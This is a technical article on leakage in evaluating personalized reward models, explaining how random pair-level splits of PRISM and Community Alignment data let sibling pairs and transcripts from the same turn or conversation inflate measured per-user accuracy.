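# Leakage within a user's data when evaluating personalized preference models

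## How per-user preference accuracy is measured

A personalized preference model predicts which of two AI answers a particular person will prefer. Chatbot developers want such predictions because people disagree about what makes an answer good. If one user likes blunt two-line replies and another wants caveats, a model of average taste serves both badly. Researchers judge a personalized model by its accuracy on choices by the same person that they kept out of training. These choices are grouped, with several to a prompt and several prompts to a conversation. If some choices from a group are used for training and others for testing, the measured accuracy can be higher than the model would reach with the same person in a new conversation.

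### Preference pairs and reward models

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which one the user preferred. A reward model turns many such pairs into a scoring rule. It takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*, and training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the other one. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write as

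$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Here *y⁺* is the preferred response, *y⁻* is the other, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot, rewarding it for responses that score highly.

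A personalized reward model scores a response for a particular user, based on that user's earlier choices or profile, whereas an ordinary reward model gives the response the same score for every user. Cai and colleagues sort personalized methods into two families. In the first, all users share one model, which receives the prompt along with a description of the user, some of their past choices, or a learned vector representing them. One example is SynthesizeMe, from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). A language model generates possible reasons for a user's earlier choices and writes a short persona, which is added to the prompt of the model that judges new responses.

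In the other family each user gets some private numbers inside the model. A common design has a handful of scoring functions φ that all users share, plus a set of weights *w* for each user:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y)$$

Cai and colleagues use two shared functions in their main experiments, so their model stores only two weights for each person. Whether a model describes a user with a paragraph of text or a pair of numbers, it derives that description from the user's earlier choices, so anything wrongly included among those choices can end up in the description.

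### The accuracy figure

Per-user accuracy is the share of a user's held-out preference pairs that the model predicts correctly. For a user *u* with a set of test pairs *T_u*, it is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(u) = \frac{1}{|T_u|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in T_u} \mathbf{1}\big[r_u(x, y^+) > r_u(x, y^-)\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the preferred response gets the higher score and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user named Ana has ten test pairs. On the first, the model gives a score of 2.1 to the response she preferred and 1.4 to the other, which counts as a hit. On the second, it gives 0.3 to the one she preferred and 0.9 to the other, which counts as a miss. Only the order of the two scores matters, not the size of the gap. If the model gets seven of the ten pairs right, Ana's accuracy is 0.70, compared with an average of 0.50 for random guessing. This measurement is crude because a single pair changes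 it by ten percentage points, and random guessing would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. Only the average over many users is stable.

There are two ways to take that average. Suppose a second user, Ben, has forty test pairs and the model gets twenty right. Cai and colleagues average over users, which gives (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) pools all test pairs, which gives 27 out of 50, or 0.54. Both methods are valid, but pooling lets users with many test pairs dominate the result, and the two figures are not comparable.

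The differences researchers care about are small. On PRISM, a data set described below, Cai and colleagues report 64.4% accuracy for a single non-personalized model and 64.9% or 65.3% for their personalized one, depending on which pretrained reward model it builds on. If a leak added one point to the personalized model's accuracy alone, that increase would be at least as large as the reported benefit of personalization.

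### What the model may learn from

Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model on training data, choose its settings on validation data, and use test data only for the final score. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) compared 33 runs on validation data to choose a learning rate and two penalty strengths. If they had compared the runs on test data instead, the winning run's test score would have been high partly because it was selected as the best of 33.

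Personalization adds a split within each user's data. Ryan and colleagues call the comparisons the model may learn from the context set, and those they score it on the target set. The context set often has only 5 to 15 pairs. Cai and colleagues use terms from meta-learning (training a model to adapt quickly) for the same split during training, calling the two parts the support set and the query set.

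Researchers also separate seen users, whose choices helped train the shared parts of the model, from unseen users, whose data is introduced only after that training. The term "unseen" is slightly misleading, because the model still gets some labelled comparisons from each unseen user before the test. In *PerSPL* (2026), for instance, it gets 12 pairs from each unseen user on the Chatbot Arena data, compared with 25 from each seen user.

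A researcher can test an ordinary reward model on people whose data it was not trained on. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) does this in its main experiment, putting all of each user's data in either the training set or the test set so that preferences don't leak between them. But a personalized model needs some choices from the person it is tested on, so researchers must decide where to divide each user's data between the choices the model sees and the choices it is tested on.

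In general, leakage is information in the training data or the user's profile that the model would not have when making the kind of prediction its developers claim it can make. Whether an overlap with the test data counts as leakage therefore depends on that claim.

An extreme case of leakage, unrelated to any user's history, shows how much it can inflate accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues found that the public code for LoRe, a personalized reward model with shared functions and per-user weights, stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore identify the preferred response from formatting alone, and the held-out pairs had the same formatting difference. Held-out accuracy was about 0.98. After they formatted both responses alike and discarded some turns with no rejected response, it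 fell to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model LoRe started from. In real use, nobody has rejected either response yet, so the formatting could not reveal which one the user will prefer.

### Three sources of preference data

PRISM is the most important data set here. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, of whom 1,396 talked with AI models in late 2023. They held 8,011 conversations totaling 27,172 turns, where a turn is one message from the person plus the responses to it. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two touching on the person's values and two on something controversial.

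The participant writes an opening prompt and sees up to four responses, each from a different model in a pool of 21. They rate each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software records a score from 1 to 100 but hides the number so that people do not anchor on it. The model with the highest score then continues the conversation, with ties broken at random. In every later turn, the participant rates two responses from that model, which differ because sampling is partly random. Kirk and colleagues note that these later responses are more alike than the opening ones and receive closer scores. Conversations average 3.4 turns.

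The Community Alignment data set is larger and simpler than PRISM. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired 3,603 annotators in five countries, who chose one of four responses in each turn, making 233,319 choices in total. Conversations last two to four turns. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes the data attractive for work on personalization.

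Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The release that Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about two and a half each. To test personalization, they dropped users with fewer than five pairs, along with prompts and pairs that left little room for personal taste. This left 131 users with a median of 7 pairs. Each conversation has one vote, which yields one pair, so Chatbot Arena has far less internal structure than PRISM or Community Alignment.

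### From ratings to pairs

Reward models train on pairs, so somebody has to convert the ratings. A turn with *N* rated responses contains

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

distinct pairs: one pair for two responses, three for three, six for four. Suppose a participant's hidden scores for responses A, B, C and D are 82, 64, 61 and 20. The pairs are A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Four slider positions have produced six training examples.

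Ryan and colleagues extract all the pairs in this way and then drop those whose ratings differ by less than 10%, which would remove B over C here. *P-GenRM* (2026) reuses the resulting benchmark, and with it the same conversion. In the filtered PRISM part, the median user has 22 pairs from only 14 distinct prompts and 5 conversations.

Community Alignment gives fewer pairs per turn because the annotator picks only a favourite. An annotator who picks A over B, C and D produces three pairs, but the order of B, C and D remains unknown. Verhoeven and colleagues use the English subset, whose 45,800 turns become about 137,000 pairs.

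For PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues count about 57,900 pairs, leaving out ties. Some arithmetic on the published counts shows where they come from. There are 19,161 later turns, and each can supply at most one pair. The opening turns are under a third of all turns, yet they must supply at least two thirds of the pairs, in batches of up to six that share a single prompt. (Readers comparing data sets should watch the units. Zhang and colleagues credit the median PRISM participant with 19 comparisons, but they count one per turn. Counted as pairs, the average is about 41.)

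A three-turn PRISM conversation, with all four opening responses present and no ties, looks like this:

```
user
├── conversation 1
│   ├── turn 1:  responses A, B, C, D  →  6 pairs
│   ├── turn 2:  responses E, F        →  1 pair
│   └── turn 3:  responses G, H        →  1 pair
├── conversation 2
│   └── ...
└── conversation 6
```

Much of this tree is usually lost before the data reaches a training script. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 530 of the original participants, represents a personalized preference data set as a list of samples, each with a prompt, two responses and information about the user. This notation is natural for training, but it doesn't identify the conversation or turn each sample came from.

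A researcher who sets aside a random fifth of such a list for testing treats the eight pairs above as eight separate facts about the user. With this split, the six pairs from the opening turn are divided between the training and test sets about three times in four. Verhoeven and colleagues describe splitting by pair as standard, and they do it themselves outside their main experiment. Eldagla and colleagues hold out whole turns instead, which keeps those six pairs together but can still put turn 2 of a conversation in the training set and turn 3 in the test set.

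## Deciding what the accuracy figure should predict

Before splitting any data, an evaluator has to decide when the model makes its prediction and list the information that could be available to it by then. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, call defining the task "step zero" because the evaluation has to fit the task. They say the split must not give the model access to anything it would lack in actual use.

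A preference model makes its prediction after the user has sent a message and the system has two candidate replies, but before the user has seen either. The model therefore has no data on what the user does afterward. How much of the user's earlier data it has depends on how its developers plan to use the model.

*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as introducing information about the target that "should not be legitimately available". Which information is legitimate depends on what the study claims. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, give the example of a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient takes blood-pressure drugs. That information wouldn't be available yet for a new patient.

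Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when training and test records depend on each other, as several records from one person can, unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. One study they cite predicted gene mutations from tissue images. It had images from the same patients in the training and test sets, although its claim was about new patients. The overlap could have been fine if the claim had been about further images from patients already in the data.

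### The same user on both sides

Claims about personalization concern known users, so each user's data belongs in both the training and test sets. One data set in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) is an extreme case, with only two simulated users, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest one. Holding out either user would leave the model with nothing to learn that user's preferences from. The researchers instead keep both users in training and test and split the data by prompt, so the 7,516 training samples and 832 test samples share no target prompts. The four labelled examples that show the model a user's preferences come from a separate pool of 100 pairs, none of which serves as a training target.

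### Three claims about a known user

Suppose Ana has had five conversations with a chatbot and compared replies in each one. In her sixth, she wants help with a letter to her landlord, and she has reached turn 3.

A developer might claim to predict the next turn of an ongoing conversation. The model may then use Ana's five earlier conversations, the first two turns of this one, and her choices in those turns. If she picked the shorter draft twice, the model can fairly use that to predict that she will pick the shorter draft again.

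A claim about new conversations is more demanding. The model stops learning about Ana before the sixth conversation starts. It still reads turns 1 and 2 when it scores the replies at turn 3, because they are part of the prompt, but it gets no labels from them. It therefore can't use those labels to learn that Ana wants this particular letter kept short. It has to apply what it learned from her other conversations, which is probably what most people mean by learning a user's preferences.

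A claim about how well the model will work some months later requires a cutoff date for the user's data. If the developer freezes the model at the end of March and tests it in June, the model can't use Ana's ratings from April and May, even though they came before the test.

| Information about the user | Next turn of an ongoing conversation | New conversation | Some months later |
|---|---|---|---|
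| Earlier conversations, with labels | Yes | Yes | Only up to the cutoff date |
| Text of earlier turns in the test conversation | Yes | Yes, as part of the prompt | Yes, as part of the prompt |
| Labels from those earlier turns | Only if the user had really given them by then | No | No |
| Other pairs from the turn being tested | No | No | No |
| Later turns of the test conversation | No | No | No |
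| An earlier rating of the same prompt, from another conversation | Yes | Yes, unless the claim is about unfamiliar prompts | Only if it predates the cutoff |
| Ratings the user gave after the test choice | No | No; harmless only if tastes are stable | No |

Whatever the accuracy figure is meant to predict, the model shouldn't be given other pairs from the same turn as the test pair, because the user judges all the replies in a turn together. A system would never have Ana's verdict on A against B without also having her verdict on A against C.

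If the first turn of a conversation is in the test set, later turns from that conversation can't be in the training data, even without their labels. In PRISM, the top-scoring model continues the conversation, so the transcript of a later turn normally contains the winning response from the first. A training prompt from turn 3 would therefore usually contain the answer to the test question from turn 1. The same transcript is fine as input when the model is predicting turn 3, since a real chatbot would see it too.

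The months-later claim is the hardest to test, because tastes can change in between. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests it with simulated users whose preferences shift from one conversation to the next. It uses simulation because a real chat history can fit several accounts of how the person changed, so the correct answer can't be established. The model being tested sees the conversations but not the preferences behind them. Each test item counts as "evolved" if the relevant preference has changed since the user first expressed it, and "static" otherwise.

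Real data for this claim is scarce. Ryan and colleagues tested their method mostly on users with fewer than 25 pairs and wrote in 2025 that academia had no large, real data set covering hundreds of conversations per user. The PRISM conversations all date from late 2023, so a high score on them is little evidence that a profile of Ana would still work a year later.

### When an earlier label is really available

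The condition in the table's third row comes from research on dialogue. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict the next dialogue act, a label for what an utterance does, such as asking for information or confirming a booking. It distinguishes two settings.

Setting A is generalization to unseen dialogues, so no correct label from the test dialogues may appear in the training data or in the labelled examples in the model's prompt. Setting B is prediction within a running dialogue, where earlier labels are allowed if the system would have them before it has to predict. A booking system has a record of its own last act because it carried the act out. In a recorded meeting, the last speaker's act is labelled in time only if someone is annotating the meeting live. Otherwise, the model has to use its own earlier prediction in place of the correct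 label, even when that prediction is wrong. Amini and colleagues did not test this substitution, so how much accuracy it loses is unknown.

Using the unlabelled text of earlier turns isn't label leakage in either setting. It is ordinary history in Setting B, but in Setting A a benchmark has to permit its use.

The setting also determines which baseline a model has to beat. Repeating the previous act is a legitimate baseline in Setting B, because a real system could do so whenever it observes that act. No real system could do this in Setting A, so there the same predictor is only a reference point. The distinction matters because, in their experiments, a leaked neighbouring label helped when the act continued and hurt when it changed.

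The same question about observation applies to preference data. PRISM participants rated responses at every turn because the researchers asked them to, but a chatbot that shows one reply per message collects no comparisons. If a developer uses Ana's labels from turns 1 and 2 to predict turn 3, the resulting accuracy applies to a product that asks its users to compare replies at every turn. Some products might do that, but most users would probably find it tiresome.

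The same condition applies to labels from earlier conversations. Ryan and colleagues list SynthesizeMe's need for pairwise choices as a limitation, and they expect the most lightweight methods to infer preferences without them. An accuracy figure for a model with 20 labelled pairs from each user is therefore valid only for users who have supplied about that many.

### The dispute in clinical machine learning

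Medical researchers argued in 2017 about when the same person may appear in both the training and test sets. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of splitting data from phones and wearable sensors. A record-wise split assigns each record at random, whoever it came from, while a subject-wise split puts all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set.

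They explain the danger with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed doesn't separate the sick from the healthy, and a subject-wise test gives an accuracy of roughly 50%. If each person has ten records and the split is record-wise, a test record at 0.4 must belong to the slow healthy person, whose other nine records are in the training data with the label "healthy". The model then reaches 100% accuracy by identifying each person from their speed.

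Saeb and colleagues used 10,299 smartphone records from 30 people as they sat, stood, lay down, walked, or went up or down stairs. Each record summarized 2.56 seconds of movement in 561 numbers, and the model predicted the activity from them. With a subject-wise split, the error rate was 27% with two people and two folds (parts of the data that take turns as the test set). It fell to 9% with 30 people and levelled off at around 7% with 30 folds. With a record-wise split, it was about 2% from the start, and adding people or folds barely changed it.

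Saeb and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they controlled how people differ. Each simulated value was a weighted sum of four parts: the effect of the disease (+1 for patients, −1 for healthy people), a random personal quirk, variation between one person's records, and a component shared by everyone. Giving the personal quirk more weight makes people more distinctive. With few people, this sharply raised the subject-wise error but did not change the record-wise error, because the record-wise training data already included nearly everyone's quirks. They then tested the trained models on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was closer to the true error, and the record-wise estimate was much too low. The gap between the two estimates narrowed as they added people, who became harder to tell apart.

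Finally, they reviewed 62 published papers and found that 28 used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.60% for record-wise papers and 13.00% for subject-wise ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because the papers studied different tasks. The review also excluded papers on personal models, which are trained and tested on each individual separately.

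The reply, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), consists of three separate statements that disagree with each other. Max Little, who had reviewed the original paper, objects to the subject-wise split itself. If each person's data forms its own cluster, holding out a person means training on one distribution and testing on another. The model may then do badly because the split removed a pattern it needed, and Little thinks this could explain part of the gap. He thinks the real fault is that the model relies on identity, which changing the split doesn't fix. He suggests running both splits and treating an unexpected difference as a reason to look for a confound.

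Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, says that the intended use should dictate the split. A model meant to diagnose new patients should be tested on patients held out entirely from training, while one meant to forecast the course of a known patient's illness should be tested on that patient's future measurements. Saeb and colleagues drew the same distinction in their original paper. In their reply, they add that data from the same patient is "mandatory" for forecasting, but that a random record-wise split is still wrong because the model would learn from the patient's later condition.

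Saeb and colleagues have the stronger argument about diagnosis. A new patient does come from outside the training clusters, so the mismatch Little describes is part of the task. Their remedy can't be applied unchanged to personalized preference models, because holding out all of Ana's data would remove the personalization being tested. Their argument about recognition still applies, but to conversations rather than people. The model is supposed to recognize Ana, but if it recognizes her landlord letter from two other pairs about the same letter, it is using a shortcut that won't exist in her next conversation.

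The phone experiment contains the same mixture. A model that has seen someone walk has learned how that person walks, which a phone that adapts to its owner could legitimately use. But under a random split, the model may also have seen the same stretch of walking a few seconds earlier or later. The 2% error reflects both, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A pair-level random split of preference data has the same problem.

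Varoquaux's formal version of the argument makes the target precise. An evaluator conditions on whatever will be the same in use and averages over whatever will be new. For the new-conversation claim, that means conditioning on the user and averaging over conversations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{c \mid u}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(u, c \mid H_u)\big], \qquad c \notin H_u$$

Here *H_u* is the user's labelled history and *c* is a conversation outside it. A pair-level random split estimates a different quantity because it puts parts of *c* in *H_u*.

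Little's warning still applies when interpreting the result. If accuracy drops when an evaluator holds out whole conversations, some of the drop may come from harder topics or a smaller history rather than from leakage. Most PRISM participants had only about six conversations, and Ryan and colleagues note that a participant has probably given several preferences on the same topic, so removing one conversation can remove everything the model had on that topic. The lower figure is still the right one for the claim about new conversations.

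### If tastes are stable

One defence of random splits is that Ana's taste in replies hardly changes, so it shouldn't matter which of her choices the model learns from. Hidasi and Czapp agree that random splits are appropriate if preferences are long-term and mostly static, but they reject that premise for recommender systems, where the catalogue changes, interests shift and promotions alter what people click on. Chat preferences may well be steadier, since someone who dislikes padding this year will probably dislike it next year.

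If Ana's taste is stable, the dates of her choices matter much less, and an evaluator could reasonably assign her whole conversations to training or test at random. But a stable taste doesn't prevent leakage between pairs that share a prompt. Suppose training contains her choices of A over B and B over C, and the test pair is A against C. A model can predict her choice correctly by learning that A is good and C is bad, without learning that she likes short replies. If anything, a stable taste makes this shortcut more reliable, because her choices contradict each other less often.

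To check their method, Eldagla and colleagues built 60 simulated users with fixed tastes, who all judged the same 1,200 responses to 60 prompts. The researchers excluded pairs that a user was nearly indifferent about, but they still held out whole prompts. They explained that splitting by pair would put the same responses in both the training and test sets, so a trained model could memorize which response wins for a given prompt, while an untrained baseline would gain nothing.

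They didn't run the pair-level version, so the size of the effect is unknown, but their counts are enough to estimate how often a test pair's prompt would also appear in training. The data has 14,400 pairs, or 240 per user, with an average of four per prompt. If an evaluator put a random fifth of the pairs in the test set, a test pair that shares its prompt with three others would have at least one of them in training about 99% of the time.

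## Comparisons that share a prompt or a conversation

The same calculation for PRISM gives almost complete overlap. Its 57,900 pairs come from about 8,000 conversations, or roughly seven pairs each. If an evaluator randomly assigns 80% of the pairs to training, each of a test pair's six neighbours has a one in five chance of also landing in the test set. All six land there about once in 16,000 cases, so the model has almost always trained on labels from the conversation it is tested on. Even a short conversation with three opening responses and one later turn has four pairs, and a test pair from it has a neighbour in training 99% of the time.

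Many of these neighbours are very close. At least two thirds of PRISM's pairs come from opening turns. The share can't be much more than three quarters, because Verhoeven and colleagues count an average of 3.75 responses per opening turn. A test pair from an opening turn with four responses has five siblings (the other pairs drawn from those responses), and on average four of them are in training.

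The calculations below show what those neighbours reveal. They are based only on the structure of the data, and no one has measured how much of this information a personalized preference model learns.

### Other pairs from the same turn

Ana rates four opening replies on a slider, which ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst, with no ties. The six pairwise comparisons all come from these four ratings, so they can't contradict each other.

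A copying baseline predicts a user's preferences using only the labels of related training pairs. If an evaluator holds out one of Ana's six pairs and gives the baseline the other five, it can infer the held-out label with certainty for three of the six possible test pairs. For example, it infers A over C from A over B and B over C. No such chain links A and B, because no response ranks between them, and their records against C and D are identical, so the baseline must guess at random. It therefore gets three pairs right and, on average, half of the other three, which is 4.5 out of 6, or 75%.

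A random split usually leaves some links out. If each pair goes to training with probability 0.8, the chances look like this:

| Test pair | Training pairs that settle it | Chance that they are in training |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C or C–D | None can | 0 |
| A–C | A–B and B–C | 0.64 |
| B–D | B–C and C–D | 0.64 |
| A–D | A–B and B–D, or A–C and C–D, or A–B, B–C and C–D | 0.89 |

The 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.8. For A–D, the two short routes have no pair in common, so both fail with probability 0.36 × 0.36, or 0.13. That leaves 0.87, and the longer route through B–C adds another two points. Averaging over the six test pairs gives

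$$\frac{0 + 0 + 0 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.89}{6} \approx 0.36, \qquad 0.36 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.36) = 0.68$$

The copier scores about 68% without any model of Ana's taste, assuming it guesses at random whenever the chain is incomplete. A better copier would pick a response that has won twice and never lost, even without a full chain, and would reach about 74% if all rankings are equally likely beforehand.

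Bradley–Terry scores let a reward model link chains of comparisons automatically. If the model learns in training that A beats B with probability 0.9 and that B beats C with probability 0.9, the two score gaps add up, and the model gives A about a 0.99 chance of beating C. This only requires that the model can memorize a score for a particular text.

Community Alignment leaks more, because the annotator's favourite response wins all three pairs from a turn. A model that has seen one of these pairs in training can get the other two right by picking the same winner. With a random 80/20 split of pairs, at least one of the other two pairs from a test pair's turn is in training 96% of the time, so a model that copies the winner when it can and guesses otherwise scores 98%. Chatbot Arena has only one pair per conversation, so this shortcut doesn't exist there.

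Filtering can break the chains. In the earlier example of slider scores, Ryan and colleagues' filter for close ratings removes B–C. A–C and B–D then lose their only chain, so a copier that has all the other remaining pairs can infer only A–D. Using chains alone, it would score 60% on that turn. After all their filters, the PRISM part of the benchmark has 16,705 pairs from 10,935 distinct prompts, or about 1.5 per prompt, so siblings are much scarcer than in the raw data. The filtered set still averages more than four pairs per conversation.

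### The transcript in a later turn

The prompt for a later PRISM turn normally includes the earlier conversation, which contains the winning opening response (here A) but not the losing ones (B, C and D). If a later turn is in the training set and an opening pair from the same conversation is in the test set, a copier can search the training prompts for the two test responses and choose the one it finds.

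This determines the answers for A–B, A–C and A–D. Of the three pairs without A, the copier can infer B–D if B–C and C–D are both in training, which happens 64% of the time. It has to guess on B–C and C–D.

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.64}{6} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.61 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.61) \approx 0.80$$

A single later turn in training raises the copier's score on opening pairs from 68% to about 80%, or to 83% for the cleverer copier. Without any sibling pairs, the same later turn would give a score of 75%. Kirk and colleagues required participants to continue for at least one turn after the opening, so nearly every PRISM conversation has a later turn that could end up in training. If a conversation has exactly one later turn, that turn is in training 80% of the time. If it has two, at least one is in training 96% of the time.

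Opening pairs make up about 70% of PRISM. A copier that gets close to 80% of them right and guesses at random on all later turns would score roughly 70% overall. That is higher than the accuracies of about 65% quoted in the first section for preference models trained on PRISM. Under a pair-level split, therefore, even an accuracy much higher than 65% would be no evidence that a model had learned anything about its users. This doesn't mean that leakage inflated the quoted results.

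A real model probably gains less from the transcript than from sibling pairs, because training a reward model changes the scores of the candidate responses, and text that appears only in a prompt has no score. But a language model that receives past comparisons in its prompt could use the transcript directly. SynthesizeMe, for instance, selects some of the user's earlier comparisons as examples for the judge. If an evaluator had split the comparisons by pair, one of those examples could contain a turn 3 transcript that includes the winning response from turn 1. The judge could then match that text to a candidate in the turn 1 comparison.

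These leaks also may not favour the personalized model over its rivals. An ordinary reward model trained on the same split learns the same scores for A, B, C and D, and since only Ana rated those responses, it can learn only her taste from them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues similarly suggest that a model they trained on everyone's pooled preferences, without user identifiers, might still have learned some individual preferences, because people's preferences divide up loosely by what they ask about.

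The measured gain from personalization can therefore be too high or too low. It should be too high when only the personalized model gets the neighbouring pairs, as when a judge with examples from Ana's history is compared with the same judge without them. When both models train on the pairs, the leak could raise both scores by a similar amount and hide a real difference. If a developer freezes the shared part of the model before adding a new user, a user profile of two numbers can gain very little from the leak, because it has no room to store the ranking of four particular replies.

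### Whether reward models remember that much

The best-known evidence that pairs from one prompt cause overfitting is a remark in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training data at the expense of performance on new data.

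"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" attributes the overfitting to each response taking part in several pairs. With nine responses to a prompt, each one contributes to eight separate model updates, so one pass over the pairs works like several passes over the responses. The reward models tended to overfit after one pass anyway. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together, as a single item, solved the problem. The model then had to read each response only once, and validation accuracy improved a good deal.

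Ouyang and colleagues had split their prompts by the customer who submitted them, so no customer's data was in both the training and validation sets. There was therefore no leakage, and the overfitting showed up as worse validation results. Had they split by pair, the validation set would have contained responses that the model had overfitted to, and the overfitting could have looked like an improvement.

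*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes grouping pairs from one prompt during training as typical and adds that it stops prompts with many responses from dominating the training. But grouping only changes the way the model goes through the training data. If five of Ana's six pairs are in training and the sixth is in the test set, the five reveal the same ranking whether the model trains on them together or one at a time. Preventing this requires at least a split by prompt. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses such a split to choose a learning rate, with 512 comparisons from 64 prompts that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. Splitting by prompt still leaves the other turns of a conversation in training, and a later section covers splits that keep whole conversations together.

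Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorization in PRISM and Community Alignment directly. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of the users, leaving each user out of five. This let them compare how well the models predicted a pair when they had trained on it and when they hadn't:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair not in training}\,\big]$$

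Counterfactual memorization (CM) is near zero for a pair that the model predicts well whether or not it has trained on that pair, and near one for a pair that it gets right only after training on it.

The models could memorize most of the data. They were language models with a billion parameters, and although training adjusted the equivalent of only 2% of these, the models predicted the large majority of their training pairs correctly after three passes. Pairs with a high CM were rare, because the models could usually predict a pair without having seen it. The models were deliberately trained for three passes, although accuracy was highest after the first, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after the third.

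To find out which pairs the models memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to predict CM from features of each pair, then estimated how much each feature contributed. They found three patterns.

The models memorized pairs with a wide margin, meaning a large difference between the ratings of the two responses, more than pairs with a narrow one. This seems backwards, since a wide margin ought to mean an easy case. Verhoeven and colleagues think the models were taking an easy way to lower their training loss, by pushing scores further apart on pairs they already ordered correctly. On PRISM, the training objective also included the margin, which may have encouraged this. Community Alignment has no ratings, so the researchers estimated margins there from the choices of other users who saw the same responses. They found the same pattern, even though the objective didn't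 include the margin.

What the models memorized also depended on how the researchers had collected the data. In PRISM, the feature that mattered most was which of the 21 chatbots had written each response. The reward models gave much higher scores to certain chatbots, presumably because of their style, and could fit the cases where a user disagreed only by memorizing them. In Community Alignment, the models memorized pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people's prompts did not differ from other users' in English proficiency or topic, but nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

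Finally, the models relied on crude rules for unseen pairs, such as choosing the longer response or choosing an answer over a refusal. They memorized the exceptions, including very short responses that users had preferred. Such exceptions include the choices of a user who consistently likes brief replies, and personalization would probably help this kind of user most. If pairs from Ana's test conversations are in training, a model can memorize her exceptions individually without learning the habit behind them.

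These results show that ordinary reward models have enough capacity to store individual judgements from these data sets, but they don't show how much a sibling pair helps. Verhoeven and colleagues kept each user's data together, so a pair was either in the training set with all its siblings or left out with all of them. Their CM therefore combines what a model gains from the pair itself with what it gains from the siblings. The siblings' effect could also explain part of the finding about margins, because the widest gap in a turn is between the best and the worst response, and every other pair that includes either of them pushes their scores further apart.

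### Weaker links within a conversation

Turns of the same conversation share more than the text of the transcript. The other shared factors described below are inferences from how people produced the data, because no one has isolated them in a preference data set.

The most obvious thing these comparisons share is a topic. Verhoeven and colleagues note that a conversation typically covers only one. If Ana asks about abortion and prefers a neutral reply at turn 2, a model that has that label can predict her preference at turn 3, where the subject is the same. But it may have learned only that she wants neutrality on abortion, which won't help it predict what she wants in her landlord letter.

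In PRISM, the chatbot that wins the opening turn also writes all the later replies. Even if a developer removed the history from the prompts, the style of those later replies would hint at which opening response had won, and the finding about chatbot identity suggests that reward models are good at picking up such hints. But knowing that Ana chose a particular chatbot at turn 1 doesn't help to predict which of two replies she will choose at turn 2, because both come from that chatbot.

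A person's temporary state can also affect their labels. Ana may be in a hurry during one conversation and want everything short, or she may be irritated and mark down anything that sounds cheerful. That state affects labels from the same sitting, so a profile built from them will mistakenly include it as part of her taste. Slider habits matter less because a pair records only the order of preference, which stays the same even if someone rates every response near "Perfect". But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings. That noise will reverse more of the pairs for someone whose scores are close together.

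All of this is leakage if the claim is about new conversations. It can bias the results in either direction, because moods pass and people change their minds partway through a conversation. An experiment on dialogue data illustrates this.

### What a leaked neighbouring label does

Amini and colleagues asked what happens when a model that predicts the next dialogue act has access to the correct label of the previous one. Each example consists of five utterances and the act that follows them. Neighbouring examples share three of the five utterances in one data set and four in another. Splitting the data by example will often put a test example's immediate predecessor in the training set, along with its label.

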